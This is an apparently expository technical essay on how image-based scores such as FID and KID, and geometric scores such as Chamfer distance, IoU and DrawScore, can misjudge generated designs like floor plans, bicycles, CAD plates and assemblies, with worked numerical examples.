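Sampling error is the easiest weakness to repair because it shrinks predictably as the sample grows. A method called FID∞ computes the score at several sample sizes and estimates what it would be with unlimited images. In the table above, tripling the sample from 10,000 to 30,000 should cut the error to a third, so subtracting the first score from three times the second and dividing by two cancels the error. The result is −0.01, very close to the true value of 0. Chen and colleagues developed more accurate versions, one of which does about as well with 10,000 images as FID∞ does with 50,000. These methods give a better estimate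 of FID but don't fix its other faults.

Kernel distances compare features without fitting bell curves to them. The best known, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), compares averages of polynomials up to the third degree in the same Inception features. It is one of the integral probability metrics described earlier. Its usual estimate is right on average at any sample size, which removes the sampling bias, and its third-degree terms can detect differences beyond the covariance. KID still can't distinguish the set of +1 and −1 from the bell curve, because the cubes average 0 in both. It also failed on Chen's noise images, which scored practically zero, as did the real photographs. Distances that use Gaussian kernels also compare terms above the third degree.

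According to Chen, *MIND* addresses the same weakness with sliced Wasserstein distances, which compare distributions along single lines through the feature space. Along a line, sorting both sets and pairing the values in order gives the smallest average squared gap. For N(0, 1) and the set of +1 and −1, that average is about 0.40, while FID is 0. Chen says the method needs fewer samples and is harder to fool by matching means and covariances.

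Many researchers now compute the same distance with features from DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. These features address the Inception network's blind spots, but they don't fix the flaws in the formula. In a test with features from DINO, an earlier network of the same type, Chen replaced real features with random draws from a bell curve, and the distance fell from 76.5 to 33.9. Lee and Pak found that the effect of the reference set persisted with DINOv2 features and with KID. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* adds that networks such as CLIP and DINO still compress an image into a summary of its content, so they also tend to lose fine detail.

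Some fixes for FID replace its single number with two. Vashist and colleagues measure realism by how far each generated image is from its nearest real one, and coverage by how far each real image is from its nearest generated one. They call this a Chamfer distance, but it compares image features rather than points on the surfaces of shapes. Two generators with similar FIDs, 2.09 and 1.92, differed clearly on both measures. Each measure is an average over individual images, so a researcher can also see which images scored worst, which FID doesn't allow.

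Calibrated tests address another problem, which is that an FID of 24.7 means little unless we know what chance alone would produce. Chen's test, ZID, pools the real and generated images, shuffles the "real" and "generated" labels many times, and recomputes its score after each shuffle. If the two sets came from the same source, the original score should be similar to the shuffled ones. Held-out photographs scored 0.86, and about a third of the shuffled scores were at least that high. The noise images scored 17.2, higher than all 499 shuffled scores. ZID also reports, where it can, whether the generated set varies too much or too little. However, when Chen removed two of the ten classes from CIFAR-10, FID detected the loss in 93% of trials and ZID in 85%.

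None of these repairs adds information about load, fit or use. Suppose a machine needs a bracket that can carry 1,000 newtons, but the brackets in the reference set can carry only 500. A generator that matched the reference set perfectly would have a true distance of 0 under all of these measures, and its brackets would break under the required load. Brackets with thicker ribs might hold, but a more sensitive test would be more likely to penalize them for differing from the reference set. Whether a bracket fits depends on the mount, which the image doesn't show.

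## Inception-based scores applied to pictures of designs

Many kinds of design can be represented as images. Topology optimisation software divides a block into a grid of cells and computes which ones to fill with material, so its output is already a black-and-white image. A floor plan can be coloured by room type, and a city district by land use. Designers already draw or render bicycles and chairs. A researcher can train an existing image generator on such pictures and score the results with the Inception Score or FID, without engineering software or a written list of requirements.

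FID is the more common choice. A review, *Computer-Aided Layout Generation for Building Design* (2025), calls it widely used and explains that for floor plans it usually compares all the plans generated for a test set with the real ones. *Unified Vector Floorplan Generation via Markup Representation* (2026) applies FID to every floor-plan task and adds other measures when the user supplies something to check against. It measures how much the rooms overlap with the outline if the user gives one. When the user specifies which rooms should connect, it uses graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the plan's connections into the requested ones.

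City design researchers also use these scores. *Generative AI for Urban Design* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) scores land-use maps, building layouts and satellite-style pictures of New York and Chicago. *Generating Lost Urban Fabric* (Takış and Akyüz, 2025) regenerates maps of Hatay, a part of Türkiye that earthquakes damaged in 2023, and judges them by FID, by structural similarity between images and by visual inspection. *Towards a Robust Evaluation Framework for Generative Urban Design* (Brama, Dalach and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field's evaluation methods, including human judgement, performance measures and statistical scores, and concludes that none fully met the field's needs.

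Researchers don't agree on what FID measures in a design. He and colleagues report it as "visual fidelity". Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *GreenPlanner*, use it for visual realism, while *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists it under "Diversity" and uses volunteers' judgments to assess realism. Each label is partly right because FID combines realism and coverage, but a reader who sees only the label could take the same score as a measure of realism in one paper and diversity in another.

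### Drawing the picture

Unlike a photograph, a floor plan must be drawn as an image before FID can be computed, and someone has to choose the drawing style. The language model in the 2026 paper on verifiable rewards writes its plans as structured text, so the researchers built a program to draw them in the style of HouseDiffusion, an earlier floor-plan generator. Thicker walls or different colours would change the Inception features, and therefore the FID, even if the layout stayed the same.

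Published FID scores for HouseDiffusion vary widely. Zeng and colleagues report 33.2, while *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.80, although both teams used RPLAN, a collection of about 80,000 apartment plans from real buildings. The teams trained and tested the generator differently, and may also have drawn its plans differently. A new generator with an FID of 15 would look much better than HouseDiffusion against the first score and much worse against the second.

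The viewpoint can also remove information. *M3DLayout* (2025), a dataset of furnished rooms, reports FIDs for pictures of the rooms from directly above. A lamp standing on a table could look almost the same from there as one floating a metre above it.

Design collections also tend to be small by the standards of image synthesis. He et al. had 317 test images for New York and 294 for Chicago. Sampling error could make up much of the score with so few images, as with Chen's sets of 512.

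### Scores set beside requirements

He and colleagues also measured whether each map followed its brief, which specified the density of roads and the share of land for each use. Their own generator had both the best FID and the best compliance at this stage of planning. They compared it with two older generators. Pix2Pix does not receive the brief, while an extended version of it receives the requested figures as an additional input. In New York, the extended version followed the requested road density much more closely, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.07 (1 would be perfect agreement), yet its FID appears to have been worse, at 224 against 186. In Chicago, and for building layouts in both cities, the extended version had the better FID.

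Floor plans allow a larger comparison. Zeng and colleagues report FID beside the share of plans that meet rules on floor area, connections between rooms and walking distance to the exit. The two measures rank the five older generators with both figures in the same order, from House-GAN, the worst (an FID of 38.1, with no plans passing), to FP-LLaMa, the best (28.2, with 38.5% passing). This is evidence that FID can serve as a coarse filter. The agreement is not surprising, because some of these generators leave out doors or windows, which changes the picture and can also make a plan unusable.

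The agreement weakens among better generators. Zeng and colleagues trained their generator, GreenFlow, on either the original RPLAN plans or a corrected set, and gave it either the desired room connections or the outline of the home. They ran each version with and without constraints on energy performance.

| Input and training plans | FID without constraints | FID with constraints | Passing without | Passing with |
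|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, original | 17.6 | 15.2 | 59.4% | 57.8% |
| Connections, corrected | 13.3 | 13.1 | 61.6% | 58.8% |
| Outline, original | 17.9 | 17.4 | 51.3% | 48.1% |
| Outline, corrected | 15.8 | 15.7 | 70.6% | 66.3% |

In all four rows, adding the constraints slightly improved FID but lowered the pass rate. Some of the changes in FID are small enough to be due to chance, and the constrained plans used less energy. But anyone choosing between versions by FID would have picked the one with the lower pass rate every time. The version with the best FID in the table, 13.1, also has a lower pass rate than the one that scored 15.8, though the two used different inputs.

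Many of the reference plans are themselves faulty. When Zeng and colleagues checked 71,125 RPLAN plans, only 37.4% met all their standards. About 31% used too much energy, 27.5% lacked proper connections between key rooms, 10% had too long a walk to the exit and 9.7% were too large. As with the cracked bicycle frames, a generator that matched RPLAN perfectly would reproduce these faults, so nearly two-thirds of its plans would fail at least one standard.

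Whether those plans are invalid is open to dispute, because they come from real residential buildings. In *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, Shao (2026), an architect at Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, treats built homes as a baseline instead of a set of mistakes to correct. One of Shao's checks compares the short side of each room with its long side and sets the limits so that 5% of RPLAN apartments fail. The same check fails 33.7% of the readable plans from House-GAN++, a successor to House-GAN. The check tests convention and can wrongly fail a plan. A similar limit, fitted to Swiss apartments, rejects a real kitchen that is 1.30 m wide and 4.57 m long. But Shao's check identifies the room at fault, while FID, in Shao's words, "certifies typicality rather than correctness".

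A better design can also look less typical. When Jiang and colleagues retrained HouseDiffusion so that its living rooms were easier to reach, as in real homes, its FID worsened from 7.80 to 9.09. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of plans, a real-estate designer had a clear preference in 41 pairs and favoured the retrained version in 34 of them.

### Scores set beside expert opinion

*Architectural Generative Model Evaluation Methods* (Lin and Ye, 2024) makes the most direct comparison between image scores and professional opinion. Lin and Ye collected 155 plans of Chinese school campuses and trained five generators to lay out a campus from the site boundary and surrounding roads. They scored the output with FID, the Inception Score and SSIM, which measures the structural similarity of two images. They also collected 67 questionnaires, mainly from architects, designers, and teachers and students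 of architecture, who compared generated layouts with the real ones and marked them out of 10.

The scores broadly matched the experts' ratings. Two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion and its larger relative SDXL, had the lowest FIDs, and Stable Diffusion had the highest Inception Score. The experts also rated these two models' layouts the most useful as a reference, giving Stable Diffusion 8.58 and SDXL 8.48. On the completeness of the layouts, however, Stable Diffusion tied at 8.50 with pix2pix, an older model that usually had the best SSIM. SDXL had the best FID overall but did not come first on either of the experts' questions.

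These results support the modest claim that image scores can pick out the generators whose campus plans look better to professionals. Lin and Ye did not calculate a correlation, and five generators would be too few for a reliable one. They also report FID separately for each test site. If each comparison used one generated and one real plan, both covariances would be zero, and FID would reduce to the squared distance between the two plans' feature vectors.

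Like FID, the experts were judging pictures. They could see whether a playground was missing or a teaching block faced the wrong way, but not whether the drains would work. Agreement between FID and expert marks therefore mainly concerns faults visible in a plan. Lin and Ye warn against taking good performance on one task as evidence of good performance on another.

### Features that respond to shape

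If the Inception network misses visible faults, a different network might detect them. *Enhancing Plausibility Evaluation for Generated Designs with Denoising Autoencoder* (Fan, Trigui and colleagues, 2024), from BMW Group and Leiden University, introduces the Fréchet Denoised Distance (FDD), which keeps FID's formula but replaces the network that supplies the features.

An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from them. In a denoising autoencoder, the encoder receives an image with added random noise, and the networks are trained to reproduce the clean original. The features therefore have to record where the object's edges and parts are, but they can leave out the noise. Training a classifier does less to make its features record the parts, because the correct label for a bicycle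 with a missing pedal is still "bicycle". Fan and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 45,000 ImageNet pictures and gave it 2,048 features, the same number as FID uses, to make the comparison fair.

*Deep generative models for engineering design* (Fan, 2026) describes a test on damaged pictures of bicycles, chairs, faces and everyday objects. Some of the damage was superficial, such as turning 1% of the pixels black, and the rest was structural. For the bicycles and chairs, the team divided the area around the object into 16 patches and either blanked out or swapped a quarter of them. FID gave worse scores to the pictures with blackened pixels than to the structurally damaged bicycles, as did the Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2 features. FDD ranked them the other way around. The team chose levels of damage at which people would find the structural errors worse, so the test shows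 that the metrics emphasize different errors but not how small a structural error FDD can detect.

The comparison with human judgement used five generators trained on BIKED, a collection of bicycle designs. The team sorted 5,000 pictures from each generator into plausible and implausible bicycles and treated the implausible share as the true error rate. A diffusion model called EDM had the best FID, 7.84, but many of its bicycles were implausible. Two others, DDPM and DDIM, produced clearly more plausible bicycles but had worse FIDs, 11.77 and 31.35. The FDD rankings followed the human error rates more closely than the rankings by FID or the DINOv2 distance.

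EDM's score is a striking false pass in a ranking, because DDIM's FID is four times as high. The evidence for FDD is weaker than the evidence against FID, since a correlation over five generators can change a lot when one generator's score changes. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that FDD gives little weight to visual flaws, which would matter if the picture were the product.

*RAP* (2026), a dataset for generating posters, pairs FID with the DINOv2 distance because FID is "relatively insensitive to document-specific layouts". It describes the DINOv2 distance as highly sensitive to spatial arrangement, but the bicycle tests suggest otherwise. Posters may well differ from bicycles in this respect, so a feature network needs testing on the kind of design it will score.

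### A gap of a few pixels

FDD is better than FID at detecting bicycles that look wrong, but a bicycle can look right and still fail. Suppose a tube five pixels thick has a gap two pixels long in a 256 × 256-pixel picture. The gap changes only 10 of the 65,536 pixels, but the tube can no longer carry any load. Blackening 1% of the pixels changes about 655 of them and leaves the bicycle intact, and FDD is supposed to stay low when that happens. Ten adjacent pixels might affect the features more than ten scattered ones, so a network could respond to the gap. But the smallest structural damage that Fan and colleagues tested affected whole patches of the picture.

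Large changes to a picture can be harmless too. Making every tube slightly thicker would alter thousands of pixels but would probably strengthen the frame. No single threshold for visual difference would accept the thicker frame and reject the one with the gap.

Averaging over a set makes small faults even harder to detect. Suppose a gap shifts a picture's features by a distance d. If every picture has the gap, the part of the Fréchet distance that compares means rises from 0 to d². If one picture in ten has it, the mean shifts by only d/10, and this part rises to d²/100. The covariance part usually adds even less when d is small. So a generator could produce broken frames 10% of the time with almost no effect on its score, however well the features describe shape.

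Shao found a similar effect with floor plans, even with a measurement that describes the fault exactly. The distance between the proportions of all generated rooms and those of all real rooms ranked the generators almost as the room-by-room check did, but it separated House-GAN++ from real homes far less clearly. The separation became much clearer when Shao compared only how far the worst room in each plan was from its limit. A single unusable room has little effect on an average over thousands of rooms, even though it can spoil an apartment.

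The best case for better features is a network that Zeng and colleagues trained on simulation results to speed up their checks. It predicts a home's energy use from a picture of its plan only 64 pixels wide. Its predictions matched a full energy simulation almost perfectly (an R² of 0.99) and took a tiny fraction of the time. So a picture can hold enough information to predict behaviour, at least for apartments like those in the training data. But the network predicts the result of a test rather than measuring resemblance to a reference, so somebody had to choose the test and run it first. It could also be wrong about plans unlike those in its training data, which a new generator may well produce.

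In topology optimisation, where a computer can calculate the stiffness of each result, several teams measure it directly. *Inverse design with conditional cascaded diffusion models* (2024) gives physical objectives priority over "classical computer vision metrics", and *Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization* (2025) reports errors in compliance (how much a structure deforms under its load) and the share of results with floating material. *Trajectory-Aware Flow Matching for Topology Optimisation* (2026) counts a generated structure as a failure if its compliance exceeds that of a reference structure for the same problem by more than 25%. It reports the match between the two outlines separately, so a structure that looks nothing like the reference can still pass if it is stiff enough.

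## How Chamfer distance treats errors in a single part

Chamfer distance (CD) is calculated from the distance between each sampled point and the nearest point on the other shape, without rendered pictures or a classifier. Fan, Su and Guibas (2016) used it in *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction from a Single Image* to train a neural network that turned one picture of an object into 1,024 points in space. They needed a measure of error that was quick to compute, changed smoothly as the points moved, and was not too sensitive to a few stray points. The Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between two shapes, does not meet the last requirement because a single stray point can determine it.

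Fan, Su and Guibas also found that networks trained this way can produce outputs that are dense in one place and sparse in another. Several points can share the same nearest neighbour, so uneven density adds little to the CD. In one test, the target was a bar that had a disc beside it half of the time. The output with the lowest average CD was a bar with a few loose points where the disc sometimes appeared, which matches neither version.

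### From two surfaces to a number

The calculation has five steps:

1. Sample points from both surfaces, usually at random.
2. Scale the shapes to a standard size.
3. Align them.
4. For each point, find the nearest point on the other shape.
5. Average these distances in each direction and combine the two averages.

With A and B as the two sets of points, the unsquared form is:

CD = average over a in A of min |a − b| + average over b in B of min |b − a|

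The first minimum is over all points b in B, and the second is over all points a in A. Both directions are necessary. If a bracket is missing an arm, every point on it may lie exactly on the complete bracket, and only the points on the complete bracket's arm are far from the incomplete one.

The squared form squares each distance, so one point 4 mm away counts as much as sixteen points 1 mm away. Papers use the name Chamfer distance for different formulas. Fan, Su and Guibas added up the squared distances without averaging. Among later papers, *TraceCAD* (2026) adds two averages of squared distances, *StepCAD* (2026) halves that sum, and *CADFit* (Nehme, Whalen and Ahmed, 2026) halves the sum of two unsquared averages.

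Scaling also changes the Chamfer distance. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *CAD-WAM* that published results are not directly comparable, partly because some papers fit shapes into a box 2 units wide and others into a box 1 unit wide. The larger box doubles an unsquared distance and quadruples a squared one. Li and colleagues scale the generated part and the reference separately, so a part with the right proportions but the wrong size can still get a perfect score.

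Alignment can have the same effect. Nehme and colleagues move, rotate and resize each generated part to make its CD as low as possible before they record the score. A bracket at half the required size would therefore score as well as one at the correct size, even though it would not fit its mount. Resizing is reasonable if the aim is to recover a shape whose units are unknown. CADGenBench's *Metrics*, the scoring guide for a benchmark of generated CAD parts, allows rotation and movement but never resizing.

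The number of points sampled affects Chamfer distance (CD) because two random samples of the same surface don't coincide. *CADFather* (2026) lists a median CD of 1.061 for the CAD-Recode system with 8,192 points per shape, and 0.905 with 30,000.

Finally, the scores of many parts can be summarised by their mean or their median, and the two can rank systems differently. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the specialised system cadrille had a better mean CD than the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-Flash (3.39 against 3.72) but a worse median (0.218 against 0.206). A few very bad parts can dominate the mean, but how bad they are doesn't affect the median. Both measures usually leave out programs that failed to produce a solid, which made up 28% of CAD-Recode's output in *CADFather*.

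### An early objection

Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, questioned both CD and intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two solids share divided by the volume they cover together. They built a system that took a picture and retrieved a similar object from the training set. Its mean IoU was higher than that of the best reconstruction networks they tested, even though details of the retrieved object could be wrong. They also showed that a car and a considerably different shape could have an IoU of 0.59, because IoU depends mostly on a solid object's interior, while the features that distinguish its shape are all on the surface.

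One objection to Chamfer distance (CD) compares two chairs with a reference. Both match it in the lower half and are completely wrong in the upper half, but one has a much better CD because its wrong points happen to lie closer to the reference. Fan, Su and Guibas chose CD for its robustness to stray points. It is more robust than the Hausdorff distance because one stray point among a thousand has little effect on an average. But when half the points are wrong, their distance from the reference strongly affects the score.

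Tatarchenko and colleagues recommended the surface F-score instead. It counts a point as correct if it lies within a fixed tolerance of the other surface, such as 1% of the width of the volume. Precision is the share of generated points that are correct, recall is the share of reference points that the generated shape reproduces, and the F-score is their harmonic mean. Both chairs scored 0.56. A point just outside the tolerance lowers the score as much as one far away, while a point just inside it doesn't lower the score at all.

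### A plate without its hole

Engineering parts often have the opposite problem from the chairs, because a serious error may affect very little of the surface. For example, a 100 × 60 × 10 mm plate with one bolt hole of radius 4 mm through the middle has a surface area of 15,351 mm²: 11,899 mm² on the two large faces, 3,200 mm² around the sides and 251 mm² on the wall of the hole. Without the hole, the surface area is 15,200 mm².

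If a generated plate has no hole, points on the reference plate's hole wall are closest to the generated plate's top or bottom face, which is between 0 and 5 mm away and 2.5 mm on average. In the other direction, the generated points with no counterpart lie on the two discs where the hole should open. Their nearest neighbours on the reference plate are on the rim of the hole, on average a third of the radius away, or 1.33 mm.

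| Direction | Unmatched area | Average distance there | Average over the whole surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plate to generated plate | 251 of 15,351 mm² | 2.5 mm | 0.041 mm |
| Generated plate to correct plate | 101 of 15,200 mm² | 1.33 mm | 0.009 mm |
| Sum | | | 0.050 mm |

A plate that has its hole but is 0.064 mm too thick gets the same score as the plate without a hole. Each large face is 0.032 mm out of place, and these faces make up 77.5% of the surface, so each direction of the Chamfer distance contributes about 0.025 mm. The extra thickness is less than a sheet of office paper and would rarely matter, but the plate without a hole can't be bolted on.

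A false fail is just as easy to construct. A plate 12 mm thick with its hole in the right place has a CD of about 1.5 mm, 30 times that of the plate with no hole. But it would be over 70% stiffer in bending, because a plate's bending stiffness rises with the cube of its thickness. If the mount has room for the extra 2 mm, the thicker plate may be the better design.

IoU is no better at detecting the missing hole, which takes up 503 mm³ of a 60,000 mm³ block. The IoU is 0.992, the same as for a plate 0.084 mm too thick, and it would stay above 0.95 even if the plate lost five such holes. *From Static Models to Editable CAD* (2026) makes the same point about small holes in large bodies, so its tests also count the holes of each radius. Bharathi and Muthuganapathy (2026), in *ABRA-CAD*, removed a 0.2 mm chamfer (here a bevelled edge) from a real part and found that the IoU was still 0.99994.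 Their own measure, which gives every patch of surface equal weight whatever its size, fell to 0.704. But equal weights also make a cosmetic bevel count as much as the face that carries the load.

The problem is especially clear when the task is a small change to an existing part. If the task is to drill the hole, returning the solid plate unchanged would get about 0.99 on CADGenBench's shape score, which averages IoU and a surface F-score. CADGenBench therefore rescales this score for editing tasks so that an unchanged part gets 0 and a perfect edit gets 1.

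Squaring the distances in the plate example makes the missing hole count as much as about 0.63 mm of extra thickness, ten times as much as before, because parts of the hole's wall lie several millimetres from the nearest surface. That is still a small penalty for leaving out a hole the plate can't do without.

The 0.050 mm figure also assumes an unlimited number of points. With N random points on an area A, the average distance to the nearest point is roughly half the square root of A/N. Two perfect copies of the plate would therefore score about 2.7 mm with 2,048 points each, and about 0.55 mm with 50,000. The missing hole adds little to either number. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, two perfect copies would score about 0.12, while the best two medians in their comparison were 0.166 and 0.173. Sampling error probably accounts for much of those medians, so small differences between good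 systems may be weak evidence about the parts.

### How the weight of an error shrinks with its size

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DrawScore*, give a general rule for errors like the missing hole. If a local error shrinks to a fraction t of its size while the rest of the part stays the same, its weight in the score shrinks to about

t^(k + q)

Here k is the number of dimensions of whatever the score averages over (3 for a volume, 2 for a surface and 1 for a line). The term q describes how the penalty depends on distance. It is 1 if the penalty grows in proportion to distance and 0 if the penalty levels off at a maximum.

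IoU averages over volume (k = 3), and each bit of material either overlaps or doesn't (q = 0), so its exponent is 3. Unsquared CD averages over a surface (k = 2), and its penalty is the distance itself, which shrinks with the error (q = 1), so its exponent is also 3. The surface F-score has k = 2 and q = 0, so its exponent is 2. A comparison of the lines in two engineering drawings, with a capped penalty, has an exponent of 1.

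Halving both the radius and the depth of a blind hole, one that stops inside the material, cuts the hole's weight to an eighth in CD and IoU, a quarter in the F-score and half in the drawing comparison. At a tenth of the size, the fractions are a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth. By the same formula, the weight in squared CD falls with the fourth power of size, so squared CD's advantage in the plate example would disappear quickly for smaller features. Parts missing from an assembly lose weight in a similar way as they get smaller.

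The rule applies only if the error shrinks in every direction. If the radius of the plate's bolt hole is halved but the hole stays 10 mm deep, the CD for omitting the hole drops from 0.050 to 0.022 mm rather than to 0.006 mm.

Edge Chamfer distance is meant to be more sensitive to small features. It compares only points near sharp edges, which *CADFS* (2026) calls important in industrial design. Its exponent is 2 if an edge has moved slightly, but 1 if the edge is missing and no other edge is nearby. The score for a missing hole therefore depends on where the hole should have been. Omitting the hole from the middle of the plate raises the distance by 1.9 mm. Omitting it would add only 0.4 mm if its centre were 6 mm from one of the long edges, because the plate's own edge is close to the missing rim. The metric also ignores smooth transitions. Li and colleagues count an edge only where two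 faces meet at nearly a right angle, so a 45° bevel generally produces no edge points.

### Comparing drawings

Chen, Lu and colleagues propose DrawScore, which compares parts through their engineering drawings. Software projects each part from the front, top and right, and keeps visible edges separate from hidden ones (those behind other material). For every point on a line, it finds the nearest line of the same kind in the other drawing. The penalty rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap passes a tolerance of 0.5% of the part's diagonal, or about 0.6 mm for the plate. Each view gets a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, weighted by line length, and the final score is the lowest of the three. Averaging the views would dilute some errors. For example, if a round hole becomes a square one of the same width, two of the three views stay exactly the same.

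The table shows the measures in this section for the two faulty plates. The values are exact, with no sampling error, and DrawScore counts each line in a view once.

| Measure | Hole missing | Plate 0.064 mm too thick |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance, unsquared | 0.050 mm | 0.050 mm |
| IoU | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Surface F-score, 1 mm tolerance | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Edge Chamfer distance, unsquared | 1.9 mm | 0.06 mm |
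| Hausdorff distance | 5 mm | 0.03 mm |
| DrawScore | 0.93 | 0.999 |

The last three separate the plates clearly. The Hausdorff distance is the simplest of them, and *TraceCAD* reports it beside CD to show the worst local error. But it would still be 5 mm if ten such holes were missing, or if the plate were 5 mm too long at one end.

Chen, Lu and colleagues tested their rule with 53 controlled comparisons on 35 models. In the main test, they removed blind holes of six sizes, with radii from 1 to 16 mm, and measured how quickly each score's response shrank as the hole got smaller. All five measured exponents were within 0.2 of the prediction. Other comparisons checked the choice of lines and of penalty. When a part lost a smoothly curved waist, edge Chamfer distance hardly changed because the waist had no sharp edges, while DrawScore fell to 0.80. Shifting a set of bolt holes by 0.9 mm left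 the F-score at 100% because every point was still within the tolerance, but DrawScore fell to 0.96.

They then scored 1,188 parts made by existing CAD agents, which are AI systems that write and run CAD programs. Of the 1,007 parts with an IoU of at least 0.95, 190 (18.9%) had a DrawScore below 0.95. Only 10 (1.2%) of the 827 parts with a DrawScore of at least 0.95 had an IoU below 0.95. The agents usually got the bulk of the part right, and most of their errors were in small features.

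The 18.9% figure does not measure the share of unusable parts. Some of the asymmetry comes from the choice of limits, because 0.95 is a much stricter limit for DrawScore than for IoU, as the plate shows. Chen, Lu and colleagues inspected selected parts and found real local errors, but nobody checked whether each of the 190 would have failed in use.

DrawScore can also penalize a change too much or too little. A 50 × 20 mm recess in the top of the plate, only 0.1 mm deep, would add 140 mm of line to the top view and lower the score to about 0.83. That is worse than the score for the missing bolt hole, although the recess might only be a place for a label. Conversely, Chen, Lu and colleagues show a wheel whose opening has been filled in. This changes a large volume but leaves the circles in the drawing almost where they were, so DrawScore barely changes while IoU drops. DrawScore also handles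 internal cavities poorly, because they appear only as overlapping hidden lines. Adding cross-sections might solve this, but the paper leaves that for future work.

### Training on the scores

Chen, Lu and colleagues also used the scores as rewards. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 106,220 examples of CAD programs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The table gives the results for 153 parts the model had not seen. "Usable solid" means only that the program ran and produced a sound solid. A lower edge Chamfer distance is better.

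| Reward | Usable solid | IoU | F-score | Edge Chamfer distance | DrawScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.2% | 0.338 | 0.307 | 81.4 | 0.242 |
| Usable solid only | 86.9% | 0.358 | 0.191 | 74.3 | 0.199 |
| IoU | 93.5% | 0.484 | 0.407 | 54.3 | 0.263 |
| Surface F-score | 85.0% | 0.439 | 0.362 | 48.3 | 0.250 |
| Edge Chamfer distance | 84.3% | 0.376 | 0.313 | 71.6 | 0.220 |
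| DrawScore | 89.5% | 0.445 | 0.369 | 53.3 | 0.272 |

Rewarding programs only for producing a solid raised the share that did so from 75.2% to 86.9%, but the F-score fell from 0.307 to 0.191. The model had learned to write programs that ran but made cruder shapes. This run had half as many training steps as the others. After a further 200 steps with DrawScore as the reward, the F-score rose to 0.369.

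DrawScore was a good reward but not the best overall. The IoU reward produced more usable solids and a higher IoU than DrawScore, and a higher F-score than either DrawScore or the F-score reward. DrawScore did better than the IoU reward only on edge Chamfer distance and on its own measure, both by small margins. The difference in usable solids was six of the 153 test parts.

A likely explanation is that this model still got the overall shape badly wrong, with an average IoU below 0.5 whichever reward was used. IoU responds strongly to errors of that size. A measure that gives more weight to small features should help more once most of the part is right, as it was for the CAD agents, but the experiment didn't test a model at that stage.

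The last experiment used as its reference the drawing that the model had to turn into a part. A larger model made eight attempts at each of 20 harder parts, and DrawScore picked the attempt whose projected lines best matched the drawing. The chosen attempts had a slightly higher IoU than the average attempt (0.534 against 0.524) and a better F-score and CD, but a worse edge Chamfer distance. Picking the attempt with the highest IoU would have given an IoU of 0.719. The gains are small, but an engineer could use this method before any correct 3D model exists, and a drawing is closer to a requirement than another finished part is.

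DrawScore still needs that drawing or a reference part and, like the other scores, takes no account of material or load.

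## Chamfer distance on assemblies and on whole sets of shapes

Most products are assemblies of parts that touch, hold or move against one another. To compute a Chamfer distance (CD) for an assembly, software puts every part in its place, samples points from all surfaces and pools them into one cloud. Dong, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASSEMCAD* that this cloud no longer shows which part is which, how the parts connect, where they touch, what motion their joints allow or whether the arrangement is physically possible.

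Pooling the points from all the parts into one cloud can give the wrong design the better Chamfer distance. Suppose a housing has a hole 20.00 mm across and the reference shaft is 19.95 mm across, so it turns freely. One generated shaft is 19.85 mm across and fits loosely. Another is 20.05 mm across and won't go in without force. The surface of each is 0.05 mm from the surface of the reference shaft all the way round. But the thicker shaft's surface is only 0.025 mm from the wall of the hole, and in a pooled cloud the wall counts as a match, so the thicker shaft scores better even though it doesn't fit.

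A point cloud shows an assembly in a single position, so it doesn't capture how the parts move. A loose part can move in six ways, by sliding along three directions and turning about each of them. Lining up the axes of a pin and a hole removes four of these, so the pin can only turn about its axis and slide along it. A clip at each end stops the sliding and leaves a hinge. Two plates welded together at the same angle could produce almost the same points as the hinge.

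### Two parts or one

Dong and colleagues prove two results about CD. The first is that any score that depends only on the pooled points must be the same for two assemblies with the same points, whatever the reference. Their example compares two separate parts with a single solid of the same overall shape, as if the parts had been fused. CD gives both the same score, even though the fused version has a different number of parts and can't be taken apart.

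The proof assumes that fusing the parts leaves the surface unchanged. When two parts meet face to face, each has a surface at the joint, and both surfaces disappear when the parts become one solid. The point clouds are identical only if the software samples just the outside of the assembly, or if the parts touch only along a line or at a point. However, even a serious defect may change the cloud very little. A 1 mm wide spot of material joining a hinge's pin to both leaves would barely change the cloud, but it would stop the hinge from turning.

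### A missing pin

The second result is that a complete assembly can score worse than one without a critical part. Dong and colleagues compare two attempts at a large part with a small one attached, such as a housing with a pin. One attempt has both parts, but the housing is slightly out of place. The other has the housing in exactly the right place and no pin. With squared distances, the scores are:

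Housing shifted: CD ≈ 2Nε² / (N + m)

Pin missing: CD = mD² / (N + m)

Here N is the number of points on the housing, m is the number on the pin, ε is the size of the shift, and D² is the average squared distance from the pin's points to the housing.

With 10,000 points on the housing, 20 on the pin and a D of 5 mm, leaving out the pin adds 20 × 25 / 10,020, or about 0.050 mm², to the Chamfer distance. Shifting the housing by 0.2 mm adds about 0.080 mm². A shift of about 0.16 mm adds as much as the missing pin, and any larger shift adds more.

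The formula overestimates the Chamfer distance due to the shift because it uses a distance of ε for every point on the housing. When a box slides sideways, its top and bottom stay in the same planes, so most points there still lie on the reference surface. For a cube, the true distance is about a third of the formula's value, and the missing pin scores better only once the shift exceeds about 0.27 mm, a little above the formula's threshold. The shifted assembly may also be invalid, since a 0.27 mm misalignment could keep a close-fitting pin out of its hole.

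However, a D of 5 mm is favorable to CD, because a pin inside its hole almost touches the housing along its whole length. If D is 0.5 mm, the formula puts the reversal at a shift of 0.016 mm.

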